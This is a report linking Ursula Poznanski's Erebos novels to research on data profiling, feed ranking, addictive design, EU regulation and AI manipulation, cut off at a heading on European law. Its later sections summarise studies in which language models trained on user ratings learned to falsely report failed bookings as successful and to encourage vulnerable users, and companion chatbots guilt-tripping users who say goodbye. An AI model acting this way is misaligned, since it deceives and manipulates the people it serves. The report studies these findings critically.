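# Ursula Poznanski's Erebos novels and real concerns about manipulative algorithms

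## The three novels and how the program works

*Erebos* is a series of three German-language thrillers for young readers by the Austrian writer Ursula Poznanski. Each centres on a computer game, also named Erebos, that studies its players, rewards and punishes them, and sends them on errands in the real world without telling them why. This report uses italics when the name refers to a novel and calls the game "the program".

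Poznanski, born in Vienna in 1968, worked as an editor for a medical publisher and wrote children's books before she tried a novel for teenagers. Her first attempt did not fit the market, so she wrote *Erebos* instead, which the German publisher Loewe released in 2010. In 2011 it won the youth jury's award of the Deutscher Jugendliteraturpreis, the German youth literature prize. Poznanski told her Dutch publisher, Lemniscaat, in an interview that she still cares most that young people chose it, since they, not adults, are her audience.

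*Erebos 2* followed in August 2019 and *Erebos 3* in 2025, and both reached number one on *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list. According to Loewe Verlag's *Erebos 2* brochure for foreign publishers, the first book has sold 880,000 copies and appeared in 34 languages, though Lemniscaat puts the number of languages at 22.

### Recruitment and the four rules

The first book opens at a London school where pupils have begun to miss lessons. Sixteen-year-old Nick Dunmore finds only eight of the seventeen players at basketball practice. His friend Colin avoids him. In the corridors, pupils urge one another to take flat, square packages but will not talk about them.

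In *Erebos*, Poznanski (2010) shows how the program spreads before she shows the program itself. Players pass it on as home-burned DVDs, but question each recruit first. Brynne, the girl who recruits Nick, asks whether he has his own computer in his own room and whether his parents go through his things. He has to promise not to show the disc to anyone or say where he got it. Another player, Rashid, asks Emily, the girl Nick is in love with, much the same questions and tells her to look at the disc alone, but she turns it down. The questions are obviously meant to find teenagers who can play for hours with no adult watching.

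Nick runs two virus scanners over the disc, and neither finds anything. The game starts him in a moonlit forest as a ragged figure with no name, no map and no menu. He climbs a tree to get his bearings, sees a light and walks to it. A man in a black coat sitting by a fire compliments him on climbing the tree, which few others had thought to do. Nick types a line of gibberish to test him, and the man looks up and smiles. When Nick asks who he is, the man answers, "I am a dead man." Nick checks whether somebody is playing a joke on him over the internet, but the computer is offline.

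The dead man warns Nick not to go on. Nick continues anyway, and the program asks for his name. He offers Gargoyle, the alias he uses in other games, and it demands his real one. He tries Simon White and then Thomas Martinson, and it rejects both. When he gives in and types "Nick Dunmore", a crowd of voices whispers the name back to him through his headphones. Nick does not yet know that the program contains an artificial intelligence that works out players' interests and wishes from records of their internet use, as the literary scholar Sriwarakan (2021) explains in *When the Dark Shadow of Virtual Reality Intrudes into the Real World*.

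Next come the rules, and Nick types "Okay" after each of them.

1. A player has only one chance. Wasting it, letting the character die or breaking a rule ends the game for good.
2. Players must be alone when they play. They may not mention their real names inside the game, or their characters' names outside it.
3. The content is secret. Players may talk to one another at campfires within the game, but they must tell friends and family nothing and post nothing online.
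4. Players must keep the disc safe, since the game will not start without it. They may copy it only when the Messenger tells them to.

The Messenger, a gaunt rider with yellow eyes, hands out the program's praise, rewards and orders. Because of the rules, two pupils can fight side by side all night and sit next to each other in class without knowing it. The rules also keep players from comparing notes and let the program decide who joins and when. The program tells Nick he can quit at any time if he dislikes the rules. In practice, according to Loewe Verlag's *Erebos* page for foreign publishers, players cannot stop when they want to, because the program decides when they take a break.

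### From errands to attempted murder

Nick creates a character, a blond dark elf named Sarius, and starts gaining levels. In *Erebos 3* (Poznanski, 2025), he recalls years later that players could see the levels only of those weaker than themselves. He also remembers that they gained levels by winning them from one another in arena fights or by carrying out orders in the real world. These orders ranged from spraying graffiti on an accountant's house to poisoning a teacher. Nick himself is told to photograph a Jaguar in a car park near Blackfriars station without anyone noticing, and he does it although it seems pointless.

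Nick's friend Jamie, who is hostile to the game, receives a mock death notice saying that he died of curiosity and unwelcome interference. Nick thinks Jamie is overreacting. Sriwarakan uses passages from the novel to show that Nick is fascinated because the game keeps spilling over into real life, and that he does not believe any player would hurt someone over it.

Then the Messenger orders him to poison Mr Watson, a teacher who has been trying to find out what the game requires of his pupils. Nick knows that he cannot kill anyone, but he does not want to lose Sarius either, so he tries to keep both alive by deceiving the program. The program detects this and expels him. At first he feels lonelier than he ever has, and he tries seven times to reinstall the game, long after he knows that it will not work.

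Only Jamie's accident changes Nick's mind. Brynne, whom the program has promised a date with Nick, cuts the brake cable on Jamie's bicycle. She expects a sprained wrist at worst, but Jamie nearly dies. Nick then breaks the third rule by telling Emily and an older friend, Victor, everything he has seen. Victor sets up online accounts for six people so that he can get into the game and stay in it. He greatly admires the software, but he is the first to ask what purpose its demands serve. His answer is that the players work together like a well-oiled machine in which each knows only one tiny part.

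For weeks the players have been hearing about a villain named Ortolan and a decisive battle at his fortress. Nick works out where the fortress is from the game's landscape, which is a disguised map of the London Underground: a red river is the Central line, a pink hedge is the Hammersmith & City line, and a golden hawk that nearly killed Sarius stands for Goldhawk Road. A hint about Ortolan's dark brothers points to Blackfriars, and there Nick remembers the Jaguar from his errand, which had been reconnaissance for a murder. He waits by the car, follows its owner to an office building and finds the nameplate of a games company, Soft Suspense.

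The game's villain is a real man, company owner Andrea Ortolan, and the program has picked its most successful players to kill him. Nick and his friends reach the office in time to argue with the players. Nick tells Rashid that there are no orcs or trolls here and that he will go to a real prison for helping with a real murder, and Rashid runs. Helen, a girl Jamie used to mock at school, refuses to listen, insists on her character's name, BloodWork, and fires. The bullet only grazes Ortolan's side, and Helen ends up in psychiatric treatment. Afterwards, at least a hundred players from several schools meet at a youth centre and finally compare their experiences.

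### McVay's two games

The man by the campfire has been telling the truth about himself. He represents Larry McVay, the owner of a London software company, who killed himself after finishing the program. McVay's son Adrian, a shy thirteen-year-old, goes to Nick's school.

McVay's earlier game, *Götterfunken* ("divine spark"), was gentler. It too used an artificial intelligence to adjust the details to each player's tastes. Adrian explains that his father wanted players to give one another presents or help one another in real life, so that they would make friends and not just sit at a screen. The later program also sends players on real-life errands, but for the opposite purpose.

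Sriwarakan recounts how Ortolan took the game from McVay. Ortolan expected it to make a fortune and proposed a partnership, which McVay refused. Ortolan then bribed McVay's employees and fabricated evidence, and a court convicted McVay of fraud and of stealing his own game. McVay shut himself in his basement and built Erebos to take revenge. Short passages in his voice run through the novel, and in the first he reflects that bait must be beautiful, so that the prey notices the hook too late.

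So when Nick looks for the person behind the program, he finds that the man, McVay, is already dead. The program still pursues McVay's aim, and it works as he intended. The harm in the first book is therefore misuse, because a person directed a working system to a bad end. Adrian rightly blames his father, telling his figure in the game that it has influenced, changed and exploited the players for revenge.

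Poznanski told Lemniscaat that she started with nothing more than "a book about a malicious game" and that the rest came bit by bit. She was interested in what happens when a game forces its way into its players' real lives. She did not mention artificial intelligence, and when asked whether she worries about someone spying on her through her computer, she said no, though she often wonders what Facebook knows about her.

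### The sequels

For years Poznanski saw no reason to continue, because the story was complete and the mystery solved. She told Lemniscaat that she changed her mind because technology had advanced rapidly since 2010 and changed people's lives so much that a game like Erebos had many new ways to enter them. On its *Erebos 2* page, Loewe Verlag gives the same reason by asking where the program would surface now and what it would do with WhatsApp, YouTube or Instagram.

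Ten years after the first book, Erebos reappears on Nick's phone as a red E among his apps, which he did not install and cannot delete. There is no longer a disc, a recruiter or a promise, so someone like Emily no longer has a chance to say no. Loewe Verlag describes a program that controls every device Nick owns, follows him by GPS and punishes him when he ignores it. He plays because he has to fear for his job, his studies and his relationship.

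The second main character, Derek, is sixteen and comes to the program much as Nick once did. The red E makes him suspicious only for a moment. He is bullied at school and things are difficult at home, and the program seems to offer him an ally against the bullies and a refuge from his home life. In return, it gives him strange tasks. He realizes almost too late that it is controlling him.

In *Erebos 3* Nick is a photographer with hardly any work and no money. There is no red E this time. Someone steals his rucksack in a park, the blinds in his flat start moving up and down by themselves, and a voice from his computer speakers says "Sarius". The Messenger wants him to put together a team of hunters, fighters, scouts and planners for a search. When Nick asks what they will be searching for, the Messenger replies that he is not allowed to say, and Nick pulls the plug.

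For two days nothing happens. Then Poznanski takes his livelihood apart in small, plausible steps:

- Eight bad reviews appear online, one of which accuses him of turning up drunk to a job. Someone sends the link to a bakery that has booked him, and the bakery cancels. So does a singer.
- A banner on his homepage tells customers that he is taking no new work until November, and his password no longer lets him remove it.
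- His email program opens and a message writes itself to Carol Hardy, a famous photographer who has offered to work with him. It informs her that her pictures have got worse and that he has little left to learn from her.

With the cursor hovering over "Send", Nick agrees to play. The Messenger says he only meant to do Nick a favour, since Nick had complained of having no time and now has some. Nick realises the program is behind the reviews. He also assumes that whoever stole the rucksack and whoever sent the bakery the link did it for a reward, which would mean the program still uses its old system of errands alongside its new tricks.

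In 2010 Nick lied to get into the game and begged to get back in. Now the program has to blackmail him, though he is annoyed to notice a faint tingle of anticipation. Victor is much keener. He has been sulking since the program told him in the second book that it had no use for him, and he joins at once. When he tries to ring a friend to ask whether he would like to join too, every monitor in the room shows the friend's name and the words "We know him." The call doesn't go through, although Victor can still call Nick, who is sitting beside him.

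The third game begins with a plea for help rather than with revenge like McVay's. In the prologue a former player, again a dark elf, fights his way back to the Messenger and begs for help. He has made a serious mistake, knows something he cannot tell anyone and is too frightened to take the obvious way out. The Messenger says that this plea has brought him back and agrees to deal with the matter, but in his own way and with no guarantee. He will not help the outcome along and does not care what is at stake. The player has no say in how the game he set going continues. On its *Erebos 3* page, Loewe Verlag markets the book as an "AI thriller" about a search on which a life depends, but does not reveal whose.

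## Profiling, rewards and recommendation

Nick's computer is offline when he types a false name and the program rejects it, so whatever gives him away must already be on the computer. This is plausible, because home computers store their owner's name in many places and ordinary software can read it. The program's later actions require profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, wishes or weak points from data about them.

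Nick earns extra points and a birthday present for his errands, and Sriwarakan recounts Nick's fascination that the program knows what he wants. The program also knows whom its players are in love with and uses this, as when it promises Brynne a date. If Nick poisons Mr Watson, other players will get rid of Nick's rival Eric. A girl called Aisha will accuse Eric of trying to rape her, and two players will act as witnesses.

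In the first book, the program gets all this from records of the players' internet use. In *Erebos 2*, it runs on players' phones, so it can also track where they go.

### What companies collect and infer

Real companies also learn from small actions that users hardly notice. Mühlhoff's (2023) lecture on data and power, *Die Macht der Daten*, describes what happens when someone clicks on a Google search result. The link leads first to a Google server, which forwards the browser to the chosen page almost at once. In the process, Google records how far down the user scrolled and whether they had already tried another result and come back. If the user is logged in to Gmail or YouTube, Google also saves the search in that account's history. Google uses these records to work out which results suit which groups of people.

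In 2010 Facebook let users tag their friends' faces in photos, and it used the tags to train a face-recognition system. From 2017 the system suggested names itself, and Facebook asked people whether a photo showed them. Whether they accepted or refused the tag, their answer confirmed that the system had recognised them. Facebook presented the feature as a way to protect privacy. It announced the end of automatic tagging in 2021, after years of criticism.

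Mühlhoff's most striking example is the ESP Game, released in 2003 by Luis von Ahn, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. It showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and they scored when both typed the same word for it. Within four months nearly 14,000 players had produced about 1.3 million labels for some 290,000 pictures. Google bought the game in 2006 and used it to build the index for its image search. The game resembles Victor's idea of the players as parts of one machine, except that von Ahn's team told players what their answers were for.

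### How accurate are real profiles?

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much a stranger could learn about people just from the ads they see. In 2022, Meta stopped letting advertisers target users by politics, religion or sexual orientation. But its software still shows different ads to different people, so the ads carry clues about them.

The study used data from 891 Australian Facebook users who had volunteered. They had answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plug-in that copied the ads on their screens between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that can also read images, described each of the 435,314 ads. It then estimated the user's traits from each browsing session and combined the results into one profile per user. It had no access to names, posts or clicks.

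| Trait | Model's correct guesses | Best guess from population statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 50% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Education | 44% | 27% |
| Party preference | 42% | 20% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues are generous in calling the results accurate. The model picked the wrong party for more than half of the users, and on income it did no better than someone who had seen no ads. Its guesses about age were closer, off by less than one bracket on average when the correct guesses are included. The model's low cost and speed are more worrying, since human judges cost 223 times as much and took 52 times as long. Anyone who runs a popular browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect the ads without raising suspicion, much as the disc in *Erebos* passes Nick's two virus scanners.

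Besides age and party, the program has to know who is lonely or easily led, and the evidence on whether software can infer such traits conflicts. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of 555 interviews in which people talked about recent events in their lives. The models' scores barely matched the personality questionnaires the same people had filled in. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the best result for any question was 0.27, for whether the person "tends to be lazy". When the researchers repeated the test with a similar model, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so anyone who checked a profile by running it twice would wrongly trust it.

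Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had much better results with spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The average scores from seven commercial models matched people's descriptions of themselves at least about as well as ratings by people who know them usually do. The different material or the averaging may explain the gap between the two studies. Still, friends often misjudge personality, so a model that does as well as they do will often be wrong too.

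AI systems are better at identifying people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents combine scattered details with public information to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In one test, based on film ratings that Netflix had released without names, the agents identified 79.2% of people from very few clues, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Recognising that "Thomas Martinson" is a false name is the most realistic thing the program does with data.

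The novels depart from reality mainly in how certain the program is about people. Poznanski's publisher describes a game that knows everything about its players, including their fears and desires. A real profile is a set of probabilities, which is good enough for an advertiser because showing the wrong person an ad for running shoes costs almost nothing. But if the program misjudged half the teenagers it asked to commit crimes, some would go to the police within days, so the plot needs it to be nearly always right. A rare exception is when Victor gets into the game using online accounts for six people.

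### Rewards, exclusion and the way out

When the program catches Nick cheating over the poisoning, he realises that it has been watching his every step. He isn't frightened, and he wants to get back in. His desire to return has less to do with profiling than with persuasive design, which means building a product's features to change what users do.

Uncertain rewards are those whose timing or size a user cannot predict, so the next try always seems worth making. The arena in *Erebos* works this way because a single fight can advance a player or ruin him, and he never knows how far behind stronger players he is, since he cannot see their levels. An endless feed is similar on a smaller scale, as the next video may be dull or the best of the day.

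Fear of exclusion keeps people using a product because they would lose their place in a group if they stopped. Nick feels it before he has seen the disc, when Colin avoids him and the other pupils share a secret. Inside the game, the Messenger's side makes it worse by warning that enemies are spying on "us" and want to destroy "our world". The fear also helps explain why Nick tries seven times to reinstall the program after he is expelled. He has a family and friends, as Sriwarakan points out, but he overlooks them. A social network does not expel people for disobedience, but a teenager whose friends arrange everything on it also loses something by leaving.

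Obstacles to leaving are steps, penalties or losses that a designer adds to discourage users from quitting. The first book has surprisingly few. Nick may quit whenever he likes, but he can never come back, so the threat of losing the game discourages him from leaving. In *Erebos 2*, he cannot delete the red E, and the program punishes him for ignoring it. Feeds use milder methods. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll keeps loading more content, so users continue unless they decide to stop.

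### How a feed ranks posts

The program shows each player a different game. Similarly, a recommender system on social media chooses and orders what each user sees, based on predictions of how that user will react. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on the tweet for at least two minutes.

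A simple way to turn such predictions into a ranking takes four steps. For each post, the system estimates the chance of each reaction. It multiplies each chance by a weight, a number that the company sets according to how much it values that reaction. It adds up the results to get a score and then sorts the posts by score:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

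Suppose a pupil opens her feed the evening before a chemistry test and finds three posts. In this invented example, the feed gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 15 and lingering 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of lingering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone insults her school | 5% | 15% | 25% | 0.05 + 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.55 |
| A classmate explains the chemistry topic | 20% | 2% | 30% | 0.20 + 0.30 + 1.50 = 2.00 |
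| A friend's concert photos | 40% | 4% | 10% | 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.50 |

The insult comes first by a wide margin because she may well write an angry reply. If asked which post she wanted to see, she would choose the chemistry post and probably put the insult last. The system can predict her reactions perfectly and still rank the posts differently from how she would, because it ranks them by what she is likely to do rather than what she wants to see. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 15 to 1, the chemistry post wins with 1.72 to the insult's 1.45, although the predictions stay the same.

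### Two tests on real feeds

Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, their browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system chose and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Because the audit captured the ranking's selections on only one occasion, it cannot show how months of exposure to them affect people.

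The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). They were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers with a worse opinion of that side, by 0.17. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better, by 0.06, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological list to those the system had picked, by 0.18.

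One drawback of ranking by what people say they want is that it can hide opposing views. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) went further in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* by changing people's feeds. In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) completed one of two ten-day experiments. After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension began reordering some participants' feeds as they scrolled. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules. In one experiment the extension pushed these posts far down the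 feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. The estimates are rough, and the true effect of showing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Seeing fewer of these posts also made participants less angry while they were scrolling, and seeing more made them angrier, but this had worn off by the final survey.

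Most of them, 74.2%, noticed no effect on what they saw, much as players in *Erebos* do not know what the program is doing to them. But the effect was much smaller than in the novel. A week of hidden reordering moved people by about two points in a hundred, while the program gets Brynne to cut a brake cable. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between the parties.

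Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If larger studies confirm this, a platform could show its users less hostility without losing much engagement (measures of use such as clicks, replies and time spent).

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike an endless feed, the program in the first book sends its players away. It ends their sessions and expels Nick permanently when he disobeys. A company that earns money from attention would have no reason to get rid of such a devoted user. Rationing can make people keener, and many free phone games make players wait for new lives, but those games are designed to bring the player back. The program is designed to bring about a murder, and a player who will not obey doesn't serve that purpose, however much he loves the game.

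A feed's operator gives weight to replies and viewing time and mostly does not care what users do after they close the app. In the system McVay built, playing time matters only as a means of getting players to carry out orders.

The program also appears to players as a character, the yellow-eyed Messenger. Mühlhoff complains that public debate pictures AI as a robot or chatbot that stands in front of us, when the most influential systems sit in data centres and quietly affect which posts people see, what loan terms they get or whether a firm invites them to an interview. The Messenger fits that picture, because Nick can talk to him, lie to him and defy him, which nobody can do with a ranking score. A real feed is more like the part of the program that Nick never sees, which sorts players and decides who gets which errand.

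### Action on addictive design

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have targeted features of this kind. In the United States, much of the pressure has come from the states. In October 2023, 33 of them jointly sued Meta in a federal court in California, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform shows anyone under 18 a feed ranked using data about them.

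The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users, including minors (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The findings were preliminary, so TikTok can respond before the Commission decides. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok immediately said it would contest them.

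On 10 July, the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, writes that Meta must disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk fines of up to $12 billion. Users would then reach the end of a page again and have a moment to stop. Players in the first *Erebos* get such a moment whenever the program sends them away.

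According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), the EU also told TikTok on 6 November to change the ranking in its main feed, For You. A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that leads a user deeper into one kind of material. How often feeds cause this is disputed. Many people once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to political extremism, but later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or existing subscriptions.

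## Manipulation: steering people towards a hidden goal

The program bribes, flatters, threatens and misleads its players. Most people would call all of this manipulation, but philosophers often use the word more narrowly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it in *Online Manipulation* as a hidden influence on another person's decisions.

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that long summer evenings bring in more customers, and so more commission, she is persuading them. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion rather than manipulation, because the offer is open and the staff can turn it down. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for example by threatening their jobs. If she threatens to sack them but has no power to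 do it, she deceives them, which Susser and colleagues count as a form of manipulation. People can also manipulate without lying, for example by mentioning a partner's old mistake during an argument so that guilt wears the partner down.

People who give in to coercion know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in, but people who fall for manipulation often cannot. Manipulation works best when it exploits a weakness and targets one particular person, but the definition requires only that someone deliberately hides the influence.

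Some philosophers object that a blatant guilt trip is manipulative even though its victim sees through it. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who notices the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration. They argue that someone who still gives in either had no real choice or acted on a bad reason.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are interested in software that manipulates people without its designers intending it, so they cannot take a human schemer for granted. They describe four elements that a definition might use:

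- **Incentives:** during training, the system scores better if it changes what people do, believe or want.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning, choosing what to do for its effect on some objective. This does not mean that it is conscious.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** a person would have been better off without the influence.

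None of these criteria is easy to apply. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in software. Harm depends on values, since somebody has to decide whether a change in a user's politics caused by a feed is a change for the worse. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, but it is unclear how much a person must fail to notice for the influence to count as manipulation.

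*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user cannot see. In *Erebos*, the steering is fairly open, since the Messenger gives players direct orders, but the program mostly hides the objective.

### Four scenes from the first book

Nick's birthday present looks like payment for errands he could have refused, but he doesn't know how the program chose it. The present delights him because it seems to come from someone who understands him, but software chose it by profiling him. An online shop that guesses well does much the same, so the hidden profiling is mild on its own. But it probably makes Nick readier to trust the program's next order.

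The bargain with Brynne is more open because she knows she will get a date with Nick for cutting Jamie's brake cable. The program exploits her feelings, but that alone does not make its influence hidden. If she understands the offer and is free to refuse, it is a bribe. She badly underestimates the danger to Jamie, and if the program encouraged that mistake, it also deceived her. Either way, Jamie nearly dies, so an influence can do terrible harm without being manipulation in the strict sense.

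The threat of expulsion is open too, since the first rule announces it. Most people would find losing a computer game more acceptable than poisoning a teacher, so for them the threat would not amount to coercion. However, Susser and colleagues point out that what people can accept depends partly on their situation. Someone with another job lined up, for example, can bear being sacked. The program has made Nick's situation worse by forbidding him to discuss the game with anyone outside it. Even so, he does not poison Mr Watson. The blackmail in *Erebos 3* comes much closer to coercion, because Nick stands to lose his livelihood and gives in.

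The divided errands fit the definition of manipulation best. When Nick photographs the Jaguar, he knows what he has to do and who told him to do it, but not that he is helping to prepare a murder. Susser and colleagues use the picture warnings on cigarette packets to explain why this matters. Smokers reasonably assume that health officials want to put them off smoking. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, people would rightly feel manipulated, although the pictures would be the same. Nick likewise assumes that his errands are for the game.

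Sriwarakan recounts that Victor realises the ban on comparing notes protects this assumption. Employers also divide up work, and a factory worker may not know where a part ends up. But the worker can usually ask, and can talk it over with colleagues.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The errands serve McVay's revenge, so the first book is about misuse. It would be about misalignment if he had meant to build a harmless game and the program had learned on its own to bribe and deceive teenagers because that worked.

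Researchers have produced something like this on a small scale. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what these users liked, then repeated the process with new ratings.

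In one test, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users could not see. The model got bad ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage users from taking the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This is the closest real counterpart to the way the program in Erebos finds each player's weak point, although nobody like McVay designed the model to do it.

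Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, but they worked badly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, had little effect on the therapy chatbot. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but talked more users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often showed no change.

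All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately created situations that rewarded bad behaviour. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products. It also exposes a weakness in defining manipulation as something a person hides on purpose, because nobody meant to deceive these users, yet a real user would have suffered just as much as if somebody had.

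Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are a less clear case. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked each reply for attempts to keep the user from leaving.

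| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, the average was 37.4%. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret. Others described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, they sent 0.23 further messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60. Curiosity explained why people stayed in this case, and with the pushier replies people often wrote back because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters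 repeated that they wanted to leave.

Much of this pressure is easy to see. A chatbot message such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" is meant to make the user feel guilty. Under the strict definition, this is not manipulation if the user recognises the tactic. De Freitas and colleagues use "manipulation" more broadly, for emotional appeals meant to override a user's decision to leave.

They suspect that companies design such replies, because most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. They cannot prove this, since their audit covered only what the chatbots wrote. Carroll and colleagues describe another possible source, the novels and internet text that language models learn from, which contain plenty of manipulative people. A chatbot could learn from these texts to try to keep users from leaving, without anyone at the company asking for it. The result for Flourish at least shows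 that a companion app doesn't have to do this.

### How strongly can AI steer people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with expert human persuaders. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses.

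The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims they made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. An earlier 2025 study led by Hackenburg had also found that the number of such claims predicts how far people's views shift. The claims do not have to be true, because participants could hardly tell accurate ones from false ones.

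Personal tailoring appears to matter less than the novels suggest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes the effects of microtargeting (fitting political messages to the recipient) in existing research as modest. There are exceptions. In one experiment the paper cites, opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when people received messages chosen for them.

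Their own experiment tested hidden persuasion directly. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks so they would get used to it and trust it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

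Eight weeks of covert argument shifted votes for or against a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 21 points. On a finer, three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable and a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Those who did also changed their views little, since a chatbot can say only a limited amount without being noticed. Users still became slightly more suspicious of it and less keen to continue. A company could try harder, for example by training a model to persuade rather than just instructing it to, but it would run a greater risk of discovery.

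The program avoids this problem because it does not have to hide its orders in a chat about something else. Players come to the Messenger for instructions, and he can press them as hard as he likes as long as they do not learn what the instructions are for. Neither experiment tested open pressure combined with a hidden purpose.

They also measured mainly opinions, whereas the program depends on people acting. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. In their own final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. So AI can also get people to act, at least when the act is legal, kind and costs little.

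The effects also fade. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the AI's effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. Erebos maintains its influence by talking to players night after night, but it loses its influence over Rashid as soon as somebody tells him plainly what he is doing.

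### Would European law ban the program?

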